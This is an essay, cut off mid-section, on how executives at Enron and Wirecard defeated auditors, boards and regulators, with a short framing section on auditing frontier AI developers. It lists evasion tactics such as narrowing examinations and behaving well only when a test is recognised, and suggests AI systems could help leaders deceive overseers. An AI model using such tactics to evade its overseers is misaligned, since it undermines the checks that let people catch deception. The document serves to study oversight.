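# How determined corporate leaders have defeated auditors, boards and regulators, and what this means for overseeing AI developers

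## The outside checks on a company and the ways leaders evade them

An outside accounting firm examines a large company's accounts, a committee of directors watches that firm and the managers, a unit of the company's own staff tests its controls, and government agencies enforce the law. Lawyers and economists use *gatekeeper* for a private party, such as an auditor or a rating agency, whose approval a company needs and on which the public relies. At Enron, Wirecard, Volkswagen, Theranos and Boeing, people inside the company still kept auditors, directors or regulators from learning things that mattered, in most of these cases for years. Whether outside checks can work against leaders who intend to evade them depends a good deal on what each checker sees, who pays for the checking, and what happens when a manager refuses to cooperate.

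### Who checks, and with what powers

An external auditor is an outside firm that examines a company's records and gives an opinion on whether readers can rely on the accounts its managers write. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies in the United States, and its standard *AS 1000* (2024) requires the firm to be independent of its client both in fact and in appearance. The client supplies most of the evidence, including ledgers, contracts, estimates and managers' answers to questions. The auditor gathers some itself, for example by asking customers to confirm what they owe and by counting the goods in a warehouse. It cannot force anyone to hand over evidence. But if the evidence is insufficient, the PCAOB requires the firm to decline to give an opinion or to resign, which gives a listed company some reason to cooperate because it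 needs an audit.

The audit committee is the group of directors that oversees the accounts, the controls and the auditors. Under *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, a rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations, this committee appoints the auditor, sets its pay and settles its disputes with management. The company must fund the committee's work, including any lawyers and advisers it chooses. Members may not take consulting fees from the company or be its affiliates, but a chief executive's old friend can still qualify. The committee must also give employees a confidential, anonymous way to raise concerns about the accounts. Apart from such reports, the directors rely largely on what managers and auditors tell them. They can replace the auditor and demand answers from staff, but they have no power over a bank or a supplier. The rule does not cover privately held companies, which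 may have no audit committee.

Internal audit, the unit inside a company that tests its controls, has the closest view. It should report to the board, not to the managers it examines. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) call for the unit to have unrestricted access to records, staff and premises, and for the board to authorise the hiring and removal of its head. Yet the Institute also recommends that the head report to the chief executive on administrative matters, and it has senior managers set the head's pay after asking for the board's views. This arrangement gives internal auditors standing within the company, but it is awkward if the chief executive is the person who needs investigating.

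Only a regulator can compel evidence by law. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces securities law, and the companies it investigates neither appoint nor pay it. Its Enforcement Division hears of possible violations from market surveillance, investors' complaints, other agencies and the press, according to the SEC's *How Investigations Work* (2013). The SEC tells investors that staff may begin with voluntary requests for documents and interviews. Staff need a formal order to issue a subpoena, and *Take it to the Top*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the Commission has withdrawn the Enforcement Division's authority to issue such orders itself. The SEC can then ask a court for penalties, the return of illegal profits, or a ban on serving as an officer or director. These powers are strong, but the SEC usually uses them only after somebody notices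 a possible violation. Other regulators test a product, such as a car or an aircraft, before the company may sell it, but they too rely largely on what the manufacturer gives them.

Overseers with more access to a company tend to be less independent of its managers. Internal auditors can walk into any office, but they depend for their pay on the managers they examine. The SEC is independent of those managers but may not investigate until years after the event.

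### Error, fraud and reasonable assurance

No audit promises certainty. The standard promise is reasonable assurance, which means high but not absolute confidence that the accounts contain no material misstatement, that is, none serious enough to matter to the people who rely on them. Auditors get there by lowering what they call audit risk: the chance of giving the wrong opinion on accounts that are in fact materially wrong. Textbooks often write it as a product:

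audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a misstatement arises, control risk is the chance that the company's own controls miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. Audit risk is the product of the three. With invented values of 50%, 40% and 25%, it is 5%. The auditor controls only detection risk, so they need to do more testing when the company's controls are weak.

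This works well for error. The PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the US standard on fraud, distinguishes fraud from error by whether the act behind the misstatement is intentional. *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for use in many countries, defines fraud more broadly as an intentional act that uses deception to obtain an unjust or illegal advantage.

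An auditor is more likely to catch a mistake than a fraud. Suppose a clerk has mistyped 20 invoices out of 1,000. An auditor who checks 100 at random has about an 88% chance of picking at least one of the 20, and will see the mistake when comparing it with the contract. Now suppose a manager has invented 20 sales and prepared for each a contract, a delivery note and someone to confirm the sale by telephone. The auditor is just as likely to pick one of these, but it will match its contract. A manager who plants a false figure can also disable the control that would have caught it and prepare the papers that the auditor will ask for. All three factors in the product then rise together, so a calculation that treats them as independent understates the risk.

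The PCAOB acknowledges that audits rarely involve authenticating documents, that auditors are not trained as experts in doing so, and that methods that are good at finding error may fail to find fraud. The IAASB requires auditors to investigate further when something makes them doubt that a document is genuine, but a competent forgery raises no such doubt. The IAASB (2025) announced its revised standard as a response to worldwide scrutiny of what auditors do about fraud. The revision clarifies their duties and applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, but it still acknowledges an unavoidable risk that a properly conducted audit will miss a material misstatement.

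### Why controls built for subordinates fail against managers

Much of a company's protection against fraud consists of internal controls, such as requiring two signatures on a large payment or barring whoever orders goods from also approving the invoice. Management override occurs when senior managers bypass controls that bind everyone below them. COSO, a committee of accounting and finance bodies that publishes a framework for internal controls, defines it as overruling prescribed policies for illegitimate purposes, to gain personally or to make the company's performance or compliance look better. COSO distinguishes this from *management intervention*, in which a manager departs from the usual procedure for a good reason, generally in the open and under a policy that allows it. Companies need intervention because no set of rules can cover every transaction, so a senior manager's request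 for an exception does not look unusual in itself.

A control of this kind works because someone with authority enforces it. A clerk who wants to pay a fictitious supplier needs a second signature and cannot order anyone to give it, but a finance director can give that order, post an entry himself after the books have closed, or change the rule. The IAASB therefore tells auditors that they are more likely to miss fraud by managers than fraud by employees. *Management override of internal controls* (2005), the guidance for audit committees from the American accountants' institute (AICPA), calls override the "Achilles' heel of fraud prevention".

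Frauds by senior people tend to cause larger losses. In *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) analysed 2,402 cases that its members had investigated. The median loss was $475,000 when an owner or executive committed the fraud and $50,000 when an ordinary employee did. Executives' power to override controls may not explain the whole gap, since they also have access to more money. Nine in ten of the cases involved the theft or misuse of a company's assets, while only 6% involved false financial statements, so the figures provide little evidence about deception on the scale of Enron.

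The PCAOB requires auditors to use procedures aimed at management override. They test accounting entries for warning signs, such as round numbers, rarely used accounts, entries by people who do not normally make them, and entries at the very end of the period. They compare last year's estimates with what happened to see whether managers tend to err in one direction. They also ask what business purpose an unusual transaction served. These procedures are sensible, but any finance director can read the standard and learn what auditors will check.

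### Five ways of evading a check

Leaders who want to defeat a checker have a fairly small repertoire.

1. Supplying false evidence: leaders give the checker forged documents, invented records or lies, or get somebody else to do so.
2. Narrowing the examination: leaders keep the checker away from the part of the business where the trouble lies.
3. Making the checker dependent: leaders put the checker in a position where income, career or information rests on their goodwill.
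4. Recognising the test: the company works out when and how someone is checking, and behaves well only then.
5. Silencing insiders: leaders dismiss, threaten, sue or pay off the people who could tell the checker the truth.

False evidence can also come from outside the company. Auditors ask customers and other third parties to confirm a company's records because managers do not control the reply, but the PCAOB warns that a third party colluding with management may send a false confirmation.

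Managers seldom need to lie to narrow an audit. The Institute of Internal Auditors gives examples of managers trying to shrink a scope the board has already approved, restrict access to records or people, or cut the budget until the internal audit unit can no longer do its work. Each of these can pass for ordinary management. The Institute advises auditors to tell the board, which helps if the board is willing to challenge the chief executive.

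Under the auditee-pays arrangement, a company chooses and pays its own auditor, so the auditor may become dependent on it without anyone plotting to make that happen. *Accounting's Big Lie*, by the Project On Government Oversight, argues that an audit firm in this position cannot be independent in any ordinary sense of the word. It quotes Robert Conway, a former audit partner, who wrote that a partner's job security depends mainly on having a list of clients, and the Harvard professor Max Bazerman, who argues that even the most honest auditors can be biased without knowing it. The concern is at least as old as a 1933 congressional hearing, where an accountant answered "Our conscience" when a senator asked who audits the auditors.

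The Project campaigns for reform, and its writing reflects that. The audit committee now stands between managers and the auditor, which addresses part of the complaint, and an accounting firm that signs false accounts risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation. But the company still pays the auditor, and nobody can tell from that incentive alone how much it biases the auditor's opinion. Regulators can also become dependent on companies. Under delegated certification, a regulator lets a company's own staff approve parts of its product on the regulator's behalf.

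The fourth kind of evasion exploits predictable tests. The PCAOB suggests that auditors count cash and inventory without warning, and check whether the boxes in a warehouse are stacked in a hollow square. Auditors can face the same temptation when regulators inspect their work. According to the Project On Government Oversight, the accounting firm KPMG agreed in 2019 to pay $50 million and admitted the facts in an SEC order. The SEC said that senior members of the firm had obtained confidential information about which of its audits the regulators planned to inspect.

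Silencing insiders helps leaders avoid detection because insiders expose so many frauds. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the ACFE cases, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and more than half of the tips came from employees, so employee tips account for roughly a quarter of all detections. The methods of evasion also support one another, since a forged contract goes undetected much longer when the person who typed it is afraid to speak.

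### AI developers, and the evidence on the question

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, make claims about safety and security that outsiders can hardly test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds that these models receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts. Outside assessors sometimes get access to non-public information, but the developer can substantially influence when they look, what they look at and what they publish, which gives it an opportunity to narrow the examination.

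Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for rating how much confidence an audit of a developer gives. Auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company only at the top level, and the researchers judge the top two levels not yet feasible. For now, then, auditors have to take some of a developer's honesty on trust. Several of the researchers work for organisations that assess AI systems and would presumably gain from more auditing, which if anything makes their admission about the limits of current methods more credible.

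Executives who wanted to deceive auditors, boards or regulators have generally needed help from staff, any of whom could refuse or reveal the deception. If AI systems take over that work, a few leaders may direct very powerful systems with fewer employees in a position to object.

Several kinds of evidence help show whether outside checks can work, and each has limits. Case histories can establish who deceived whom, and how, because investigators had subpoenas and access to the company's emails. But they cover only schemes that came to light, so they cannot be used to measure how often checks succeed or fail. Large statistical studies can compare who finds fraud and at what cost, though the ACFE cautions that its cases do not include all fraud, and any estimate of undetected fraud rests on assumptions. Models and experiments can isolate a single cause, such as who pays the auditor, but they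 do so in settings simpler than a large company or in another industry. Evidence about AI developers is the most directly relevant, but it covers only a few years, and much of it comes from the developers.

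## Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron was a Houston energy company that started with pipelines and power plants and became a large trader of gas and electricity contracts. In 2001 it had more than 20,000 employees and ranked seventh among US public companies. On 16 October that year it announced heavy losses on deals with a partnership that its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, had created and managed, and on 2 December it filed for bankruptcy. Its external auditor, Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, had given Enron a clean opinion every year. Andersen stopped auditing listed companies within nine months of the bankruptcy filing.

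Much of the public record comes from two investigations. Powers, Troubh and Winokur examined the partnerships for Enron's board in *Report of Investigation* (2002). They could not compel anyone to testify, Fastow declined to answer most questions, and Andersen let none of its knowledgeable staff speak to them. Winokur had chaired the finance committee that approved several of the deals, so only Powers and Troubh wrote the passages that judge the board. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations used subpoenas, gathered more than a million pages and interviewed 13 directors for *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). The two reports agree on most of the facts, but the senators judged the directors more harshly.

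### Booking profits early

Enron's trading business needed large lines of credit, and the company needed a good credit rating to borrow cheaply. But it was also investing heavily in power plants and broadband networks that would earn little for one to three years. More borrowing would have hurt the rating, and issuing new shares would have lowered earnings per share. Enron's managers therefore wanted to report profits before the business earned them and to keep debt off the company's books.

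Mark-to-market accounting helped Enron report higher profits. A company using it values an asset or contract at the current market price each quarter and books any change as a profit or loss. This is sensible for a listed share, but a ten-year contract to supply a power plant with gas may have no market price, so the company has to estimate one. Suppose the company expects such a contract to bring in $10 million a year more than it costs. Under conventional accounting, it books $10 million each year. Under mark-to-market, it books the present value of all ten years when it signs, which is about $61 million at a discount rate of 10%. If the managers then raise their estimate to $12 million a year, they can book about another $12 million at once, although no customer has paid anything.

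Enron's directors knew these estimates mattered. In May 2000 they heard about a dispute between divisions over how to value energy contracts, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that they did not object when the company chose the more aggressive model. Enron also marked to market its "merchant investments", mostly stakes in other companies. Many rose sharply in value and then fell in late 2000, and each fall could appear as a loss in that quarter's results.

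### The 3% rule

A special purpose entity is a company, partnership or trust set up for a narrow purpose, such as owning one building. In the late 1990s, a company could leave such an entity's debts off its own balance sheet if an independent owner controlled the entity and invested an amount equal to at least 3% of its assets. The owner's money had to stay at risk throughout, but lenders could supply the other 97%.

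Chewco, which Enron used from 1997, shows how small the margin was. Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, jointly controlled an investment partnership called JEDI, so Enron did not have to report JEDI's debts as its own. When Enron wanted to buy CalPERS out, it needed a new independent partner and could not find one. Michael Kopper, who worked for Fastow, set up Chewco to buy the stake instead. At the end of 1997 Chewco's balance sheet looked roughly like this, in millions of dollars:

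| What Chewco owned | | Where the money came from | | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake in JEDI | 383 | Loan from Barclays, guaranteed by Enron | 240 | 63% |
| | | Advance from JEDI itself | 132 | 34% |
| | | Outside "equity" | 11.5 | 3% |
| Total (rounded) | 383 | Total (rounded) | 383 | 100% |

Chewco narrowly passed the test on paper. But Barclays had also lent nearly all of the $11.5 million, using documents that let the bank call it a loan while Enron called it equity. Barclays then demanded $6.6 million in cash as security, which JEDI supplied. Money secured by cash is not at risk, so at most $4.9 million could count, or about 1.3% of the total. Chewco therefore failed the test, which meant that JEDI failed too.

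Enron corrected this in November 2001, together with a similar mistake in one of Fastow's partnerships. The correction removed $508 million, or 19%, of the net income Enron had reported for 1997 to 2000, and added more than $500 million of debt to each year's balance sheet. Powers and colleagues could not establish whether carelessness or self-interest explained the shortfall. Kopper and a friend had collected more than $10 million from Enron on a $125,000 investment. Kopper pleaded guilty to fraud and money-laundering conspiracies in August 2002.

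In 1999, Fastow set up two partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, to trade with Enron while he remained its chief financial officer. Enron sold them assets near the end of a quarter, which took the assets off its books and sometimes produced a gain. It later bought back five of the seven assets it had sold them in late 1999. One was a 13% stake in a troubled Brazilian power project, for which LJM1 had paid $11.3 million. Because the sale supposedly ended Enron's control of the project, Enron could book $65 million of mark-to-market profit on a related gas contract. Enron repurchased the stake for $14.4 million in 2001, although the project had probably lost much of its value by then.

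### Hedges backed by Enron's own shares

A company hedges an investment by paying someone else to bear the loss if its value falls. Enron's managers wanted to hedge the merchant investments, but many of these were too large and too hard to sell for any outsider to take on the risk. So in 2000 they created four special purpose entities, the Raptors, to take it on instead.

1. LJM2 put $30 million into the entity as its independent owner. Enron put in its own shares, and contracts to receive more of them, with a market value of $537 million. It valued them at a discount of about 35% because the entity could not sell them for three years, and it counted the discount as a cushion against losses.
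2. Enron paid the entity $41 million for an option on Enron's own shares. The entity passed $41 million on to LJM2, which thus had its money back with $11 million of profit. The accountants still treated the original $30 million as being at risk.
3. The entity promised to pay Enron for any fall in the value of a list of investments. If one of them lost $100 million, Enron recorded a $100 million loss on the investment and a $100 million gain on the promise, and its reported profit did not change.

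The entity had almost nothing to pay with except Enron's shares. Powers and colleagues wrote that "Enron was hedging risk with itself." Enron and LJM2 agreed on many of these promises in mid-September 2000 but dated them 3 August, when Avici Systems, one of the investments, had traded at its highest price ever. This let Enron offset nearly $75 million of losses that had already happened. The investigators found no direct evidence of why anyone chose that date.

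The scheme could survive a fall in the value of either the investments or Enron's shares, but not both, and both fell. By March 2001 the Raptors were about $500 million short. Managers added more than $800 million of contracts for Enron shares and recorded a loss of only $37 million. When Enron closed the Raptors in September 2001, it took a pre-tax charge of $710 million. It also cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion, mostly to correct an error in how it had accounted for the shares it gave the Raptors. Excluding that charge, Enron reported pre-tax earnings of $1.5 billion from the third quarter of 2000 to the third quarter of 2001. Without the Raptors, it would have reported $429 million.

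### What the directors knew

Andersen told Enron's audit committee about risky accounting once or twice a year from 1999 to 2001. At a meeting in London in February 1999, David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron work, gave the directors a single sheet that marked every accounting issue with at least one "H", for high risk. He had written on his own copy, which the directors never received, that Andersen was "on board" but that many of the practices "push limits". A second Andersen partner said through his lawyer that Duncan had made the point aloud. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the committee, did not recall it and said that Andersen usually expressed comfort. Everyone involved had reasons in 2002 to remember the meeting in his own favour. The sheet supports the partners' version, but Andersen recommended no change, and directors can easily discount a warning from an auditor who then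 approves the accounts.

Directors needed no expertise to understand the proposal to let Fastow run LJM1. Enron's code of conduct barred employees from profiting from a company that did business with Enron, and the board had to decide whether to waive that rule for Fastow, who controlled Enron's finances. Directors received the papers by fax three days before an hour-long telephone meeting in June 1999, which also covered a share split and a new corporate jet. They approved LJM1, then LJM2 in October, and a third fund a year later.

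Andersen had disliked the idea from the start. One of its accounting specialists wrote to Duncan that it meant "Conflicts galore" and asked why any sane director would approve it. Duncan agreed, and said Andersen would accept the idea only if the board approved it. The directors later said that Andersen's acceptance had reassured them, so the auditor and the board had each relied on the other to be the safeguard.

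The board's controls required two senior officers to approve every LJM deal and the audit committee to review the deals each year. For the first review, in February 2000, the committee received a one-page list of eight transactions, each described in ten words or fewer, and spent at most half an hour on it. The officers checked procedure or Enron's risk, not whether the terms were fair. On at least 13 deals, the negotiators on both sides reported to Fastow.

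The directors told the Subcommittee that managers and Andersen had deceived them, and that they could not be blamed for problems that others had concealed. This is partly true. Fastow told a board committee that Chewco had no affiliation with Enron, and no outside director recalled hearing of Kopper's role. Managers did not tell the board about the March 2001 restructuring of the Raptors. Fastow later pleaded guilty to fraud conspiracies, and in 2006 a jury convicted Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's former chief executive, of crimes including lying to its auditors.

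But the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the board had known about and authorised much of what went wrong. In October 2000 the finance committee saw a chart showing that $27 billion of Enron's $60 billion in assets was off its balance sheet. The presentation on the first Raptor listed a fall in Enron's own share price as a risk, and the corporate secretary noted during the meeting that the deal "Does not transfer economic risk". Powers and colleagues interpreted the same papers somewhat more charitably, and thought that many directors had not understood the Raptors.

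The best test of the defence is whether a question would have uncovered what the managers hid. A question might not have uncovered the truth about Chewco, but it did uncover Fastow's earnings. In October 2000 the finance committee asked for a review of his pay from the partnerships. Charles LeMaistre, who chaired the compensation committee, twice asked an Enron official about the outside income of all senior officers. He avoided naming Fastow for fear of gossip, and let the matter drop when he got no answer. A year later, after a newspaper story, he and another director telephoned Fastow and asked what he had earned. Fastow said $45 million. LeMaistre wrote "incredible" in the margin of his notes, and the board put Fastow on leave the next day.

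Enron's directors were deceived about important things, but they had also stopped asking questions. Money may have been part of the reason. Enron paid its directors about $350,000 each in 2000, more than twice the average at large US companies. Most of the outside directors also had other financial ties to the company, such as a consulting contract or donations to an institution they worked for. But the directors without such ties did not object either.

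### Andersen's doubts and its fees

In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for the audit. Andersen also did much of Enron's internal auditing. Enron called the combination an "integrated audit", and most directors saw it as an advantage, because Andersen's staff were in the building every day and helped to design the most complicated deals from the start. But the same firm advised on the Raptors, tested the company's controls and gave the public an opinion on the results, so Enron had largely lost the separate view that internal audit is supposed to provide.

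Andersen rated Enron a "Maximum" risk client in 1999 and 2000. On 5 February 2001, 14 of its senior partners met to decide whether to keep the company as a client. According to an email written the next day, they discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest and described Enron's mark-to-market earnings as "intelligent gambling". They kept Enron, reasoning that Andersen had the right people and processes in place. A week later Duncan told the audit committee that Andersen would give an unqualified opinion, but did not mention the meeting. In March, at Enron's request, Andersen removed Carl Bass, a senior partner, from his role overseeing the Enron work. The directors told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that they had not known about his removal either.

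The fees are a weak explanation for Andersen's silence as a firm, because $52 million was well under 1% of its worldwide revenue and it stood to lose far more if it lost its reputation. Duncan, in Houston, had more at stake personally. He had led the Enron work since 1997, and a partner in that position stood to lose most of his practice if the client left. A client that can have a critical partner moved elsewhere also does not need to corrupt the whole firm. When a senator asked Jaedicke whether he had ever known an auditor to admit being too close to management, he replied, "They would not last very long if they did that."

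### Regulators, analysts and rating agencies

The SEC also missed the deception. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002) found that the SEC had reviewed none of the annual reports Enron filed after 1997, when the company's business changed most. A review might not have caught the deception, since Enron's published notes on the partnerships were nearly unreadable. But the notes did disclose that a senior officer ran entities trading with the company, and SEC staff could have demanded an explanation.

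All 15 analysts who covered Enron at major Wall Street firms were telling investors to buy its shares when news of the misdeeds first emerged. Three weeks later, after Fastow had gone and Enron had announced it would restate more than four years of accounts, ten still recommended buying. Their employers wanted Enron's investment banking business. The rating agencies lacked that particular conflict, yet they rated Enron's debt as investment grade until four days before the bankruptcy. Staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs blamed a lack of diligence and said the agencies had not asked probing enough questions. Conflicts of interest therefore cannot explain the whole failure, and several watchdogs also seem to have assumed that another watchdog had checked Enron.

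### Sherron Watkins's letter

Some employees did object. Enron's treasurer, Jeffrey McMahon, said he went to Skilling in March 2000 with concerns about the LJM deals, including the pressure Fastow put on the staff who negotiated for Enron. That September a company lawyer, Stuart Zisman, wrote that the choice of investments for the Raptors might suggest that Enron was "cooking" its books. Senior colleagues thought he was wrong and took no action.

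Sherron Watkins, an accountant who had spent eight years at Andersen, was working for Fastow. In August 2001, just after Skilling resigned unexpectedly, she sent an unsigned one-page letter to Kenneth Lay, Enron's chairman, describing the problems with the Raptors and warning that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". She then identified herself and met with him for about an hour. Lay found the letter alarming and promised an investigation.

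He and the company's general counsel gave the job to Vinson & Elkins, the law firm that had prepared documents for the Raptors. Watkins had pointed out the conflict. The general counsel and the firm agreed that the firm would not question Andersen's accounting advice or examine individual deals in detail. Its lawyers interviewed eight Enron officers and two Andersen partners before interviewing Watkins. They reported on 15 October that the facts did not justify a wider independent investigation, although the "bad cosmetics" of the Raptors created a serious risk of bad publicity. Powers and colleagues concluded that the investigation's scope had largely predetermined its result.

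The outside directors heard about an anonymous employee's letter at a meeting in early October. According to their interviews, nobody mentioned the Raptors, and none of the directors asked to read the letter or asked who had written it. Watkins, the author, was right about several of the main problems, but her warning did not expose Enron. Falling share prices made the Raptors unsustainable, Andersen withdrew its support for part of the accounting in September, and journalists then examined Fastow's partnerships. The letter became public only in January 2002, after the bankruptcy.

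### The shredding and the end of Andersen

On 12 October 2001 one of Andersen's in-house lawyers reminded the Enron team about the firm's policy on keeping and destroying documents. The same day, somebody amended an Andersen memorandum from December 2000 about a temporary fix for the Raptors. The original recorded that the team had consulted two partners in Chicago, and the amended version added that these partners had advised against the fix. On 23 October, with an SEC inquiry under way, Duncan told his staff to follow the document policy. They shredded large quantities of paper and deleted emails until shortly after the SEC's subpoena arrived on 8 November.

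A federal jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002. The firm stopped auditing listed companies at the end of August, and economists later used its clients' forced move to new auditors as a natural experiment. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005) because the trial judge's instructions had allowed jurors to convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong or had a particular official proceeding in mind. The Court did not find that the shredding was innocent, and by then little of the firm remained to retry.

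### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after the telecoms company WorldCom filed for a bankruptcy even larger than Enron's. Until then, accounting firms had mostly reviewed one another. Deloitte & Touche reviewed Andersen in late 2001, including its Houston office, but did not look at its work for Enron. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to write auditing standards, inspect audit firms and discipline them. The SEC oversees the PCAOB, and listed companies and brokers fund it through compulsory fees, so it does not depend on the goodwill of the firms it inspects.

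The Act also addressed the relationships that had weakened the checks on Enron. It bars an audit firm from doing a client's internal auditing or many kinds of consulting for it, and requires the firm's lead partner to leave the account after five years. It gave audit committees authority over the auditor and a confidential channel for complaints. The SEC must review every listed company's filings at least every three years. Companies may not retaliate against employees who report suspected fraud, and anyone who destroys documents to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not yet begun, faces up to 20 years in prison.

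Executives also took on more personal risk. Chief executives and chief financial officers must certify the accounts, and the Act bars them from misleading the auditor. Managers must report each year on the company's internal controls, and at larger companies the auditor checks that report. The Act also banned most company loans to executives. Lay had drawn more than $77 million from an Enron credit line in one year and repaid it in Enron shares, which let him sell stock without promptly disclosing the sales.

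Congress was less able to require curiosity from directors. Companies must now disclose whether their audit committee includes a financial expert, but Enron's committee would easily have met that standard because Jaedicke was a former accounting professor and another member was a chartered accountant.

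## Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard, a company based near Munich, processed card payments for online shops. In September 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. On 18 June 2020 it announced that its auditor, EY, could not find enough evidence for €1.9 billion of cash, about a quarter of its total assets. Four days later it said the money probably did not exist, and on 25 June it filed for insolvency.

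Enron's managers had used deals so complicated that many directors may not have understood them, whereas Wirecard made a simple claim that banks in Asia held certain sums. The banks could have said whether this was true, but EY still gave the company clean audit opinions for about ten years.

### Profits from three partners

An acquirer is a licensed firm that accepts card payments on a shop's behalf and keeps a fee. Wirecard said it lacked licences in parts of Asia, so it referred shops to partners that had them, for a commission. It called this third-party acquiring, and most of it supposedly ran through three companies in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. Prosecutors say Wirecard's managers fabricated this business.

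According to Wirecard's accounts, the partners paid the commissions to a trustee, who kept the money in bank accounts on Wirecard's behalf as security in case shops failed to refund their customers. This arrangement made invented sales easier to hide. Suppose a company makes up €100 million of commission. Its profit rises by €100 million, and its balance sheet needs an asset to match. The company could record an unpaid bill for a while, but auditors worry about customers who never pay. If it says instead that the partner has paid a trustee, it can record the money as cash, which few readers of accounts question. The false cash stays on the balance sheet, and the company has to add more each year to keep reporting invented profits. Wirecard still needed real money to operate, and prosecutors say that banks and bond investors supplied more than €3 billion.

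The profits were implausible even without evidence of forgery. Internal spreadsheets obtained by the *Financial Times* (FT) showed that the three partners contributed 95% of Wirecard's 2016 operating profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020), which Wirecard's supervisory board commissioned, quotes the figures at length. One partner handled €4.2 billion of payments and produced €173 million of profit, or about 4% of the payments' value. Wirecard earned roughly 0.2% on the rest of the €62 billion it processed that year. A partner might have had unusually risky customers who paid high fees, but the gap gave an auditor good reason to ask who these customers were.

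### The reply that never came from the bank

Auditors check an ordinary bank balance by asking the bank to confirm it. After Wirecard collapsed, the FT reported that in its audits of the 2016 to 2018 accounts, EY had not sought confirmation from the Singapore bank that supposedly held up to €1 billion of the money. EY had relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. In 2025 a Singapore court convicted the head of the trustee firm of falsifying letters saying it held money for Wirecard.

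A trustee's letter is evidence of what the trustee is willing to write. An independent confirmation would have taken four steps.

1. The auditor finds the bank's address for itself, without using details from the client or the trustee.
2. The trustee, as the account holder, authorises the bank to answer. A refusal is a warning in its own right.
3. The auditor asks the bank's central office whether the account exists, who owns it and for whose benefit, how much it held on the last day of the year, and whether anyone has a claim on the money.
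4. The bank replies to the auditor directly.

Anyone trying to deceive the auditor would then have needed an accomplice at the bank as well as a compliant trustee, which is harder to arrange but not impossible. In late 2019 the money supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines, and in March 2020 documents in the banks' names purported to confirm the balances. In June the banks said that the documents were false and that Wirecard was not a customer. One blamed a rogue employee, and the other suspended an assistant manager whose signature appeared on a document. KPMG had already declined to rely on the documents until the banks' own neutral offices for such enquiries confirmed the balances. The pandemic had delayed those confirmations.

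A successful payment from the account would not have proved that the €1.9 billion existed either. In 2018, Wirecard received €50 million that purportedly came from one of the trustee accounts. The company's chief accountant later admitted forging documents for KPMG's special audit, according to *Wirecard’s former top accountant admits forging documents for KPMG special audit* (2022), a news story copied on the blog amediadragon. Police found that he had forged papers about the €50 million payment, and that these papers then went to both KPMG and EY. He denied any part in the wider fraud.

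EY said in June 2020 that even a very thorough audit may not uncover a fraud in which people at several institutions conspire. That is fair as a general point, and the Philippine documents support it. But in earlier years EY made the fraud easier to hide by accepting a weaker form of evidence. EY eventually pressed the banks for an answer, and Wirecard collapsed within days of their reply.

### Warnings from insiders, short sellers and journalists

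The FT began publishing doubts about Wirecard's accounts in 2015. In February 2016 two short sellers, Fraser Perring and Matthew Earl, anonymously published a report accusing the company of money laundering and other crimes. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, so the two stood to profit if people believed the report. BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, investigated them and other traders for market manipulation. Private investigators followed Earl.

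Insiders raised concerns too. An EY employee alleged in 2016 that Wirecard managers had committed fraud in India and that one had tried to bribe an EY auditor. EY's forensic staff investigated, but the FT later reported that the inquiry had ended early at Wirecard's request. In 2018 Pav Gill, a lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office, started an internal investigation after colleagues reported forged and backdated contracts. Jan Marsalek, the chief operating officer, took charge of the investigation, and Gill left the company under pressure. His documents reached the FT, which published its first article about the Singapore allegations on 30 January 2019.

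Wirecard's share price fell sharply. On 18 February BaFin banned investors from taking new short positions in the company for two months, the first such ban on a single share in Germany. It said Wirecard was important to the economy and that a loss of confidence could spread through the market. Munich prosecutors had passed BaFin an allegation from Wirecard's side that journalists were extorting the company. In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against two FT reporters and several short sellers for suspected market manipulation. The prosecutors dropped the case against the reporters in September 2020, after Wirecard collapsed.

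BaFin had some grounds for suspicion, since traders had taken short positions shortly before the articles appeared. But short sellers can also profit from articles that are true. BaFin needed to investigate both the trading and the accounts, but it focused mostly on the trading and asked another body to look at the accounts. Its ban on short selling also signaled to investors that it thought the critics were the problem.

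On 15 October 2019 the FT published the spreadsheets. It had tried to contact 34 customers whose payments supposedly ran through the Dubai partner. Some no longer existed, and others denied any relationship with the company (FinTech Futures, *KPMG’s Wirecard audit fails to verify payments processing profits*). Wirecard denied wrongdoing, but its supervisory board, the separate board that oversees a German company's managers, hired KPMG to investigate.

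### What KPMG could not find

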